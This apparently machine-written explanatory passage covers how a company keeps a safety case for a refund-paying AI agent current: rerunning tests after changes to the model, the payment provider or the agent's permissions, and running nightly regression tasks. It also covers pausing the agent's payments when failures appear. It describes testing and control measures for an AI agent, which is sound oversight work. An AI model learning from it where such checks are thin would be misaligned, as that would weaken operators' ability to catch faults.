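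When the system changes, the company can use the safety case to decide which tests to repeat. A new model could affect every claim that depends on the agent's behaviour, so the company needs to repeat the full set. A new payment provider mainly affects double payments and the approval limit. If the agent gains the power to grant store credit, the company must revisit its hazard list, because the running total doesn't cover credit. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports a comparable rule for OpenAI's own models, under which OpenAI must update its framework's documents if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

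Small changes need testing too. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, but later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. The refund company can't afford 30,000 runs every time somebody corrects a sentence in the agent's instructions. It could run the cases that failed before and a few hundred ordinary tasks after every change, and save the full set for new models, tools and permissions.

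Some changes come from outside the company. The payment provider may shorten its timeouts, or the supplier may update the rented model without notice. The company can catch these changes by running the same 200 tasks every night. If the agent normally passes them all but fails six on a Tuesday, the engineers should ask the provider and the supplier what has changed since Monday's run, and stop the agent from making payments until they find out.
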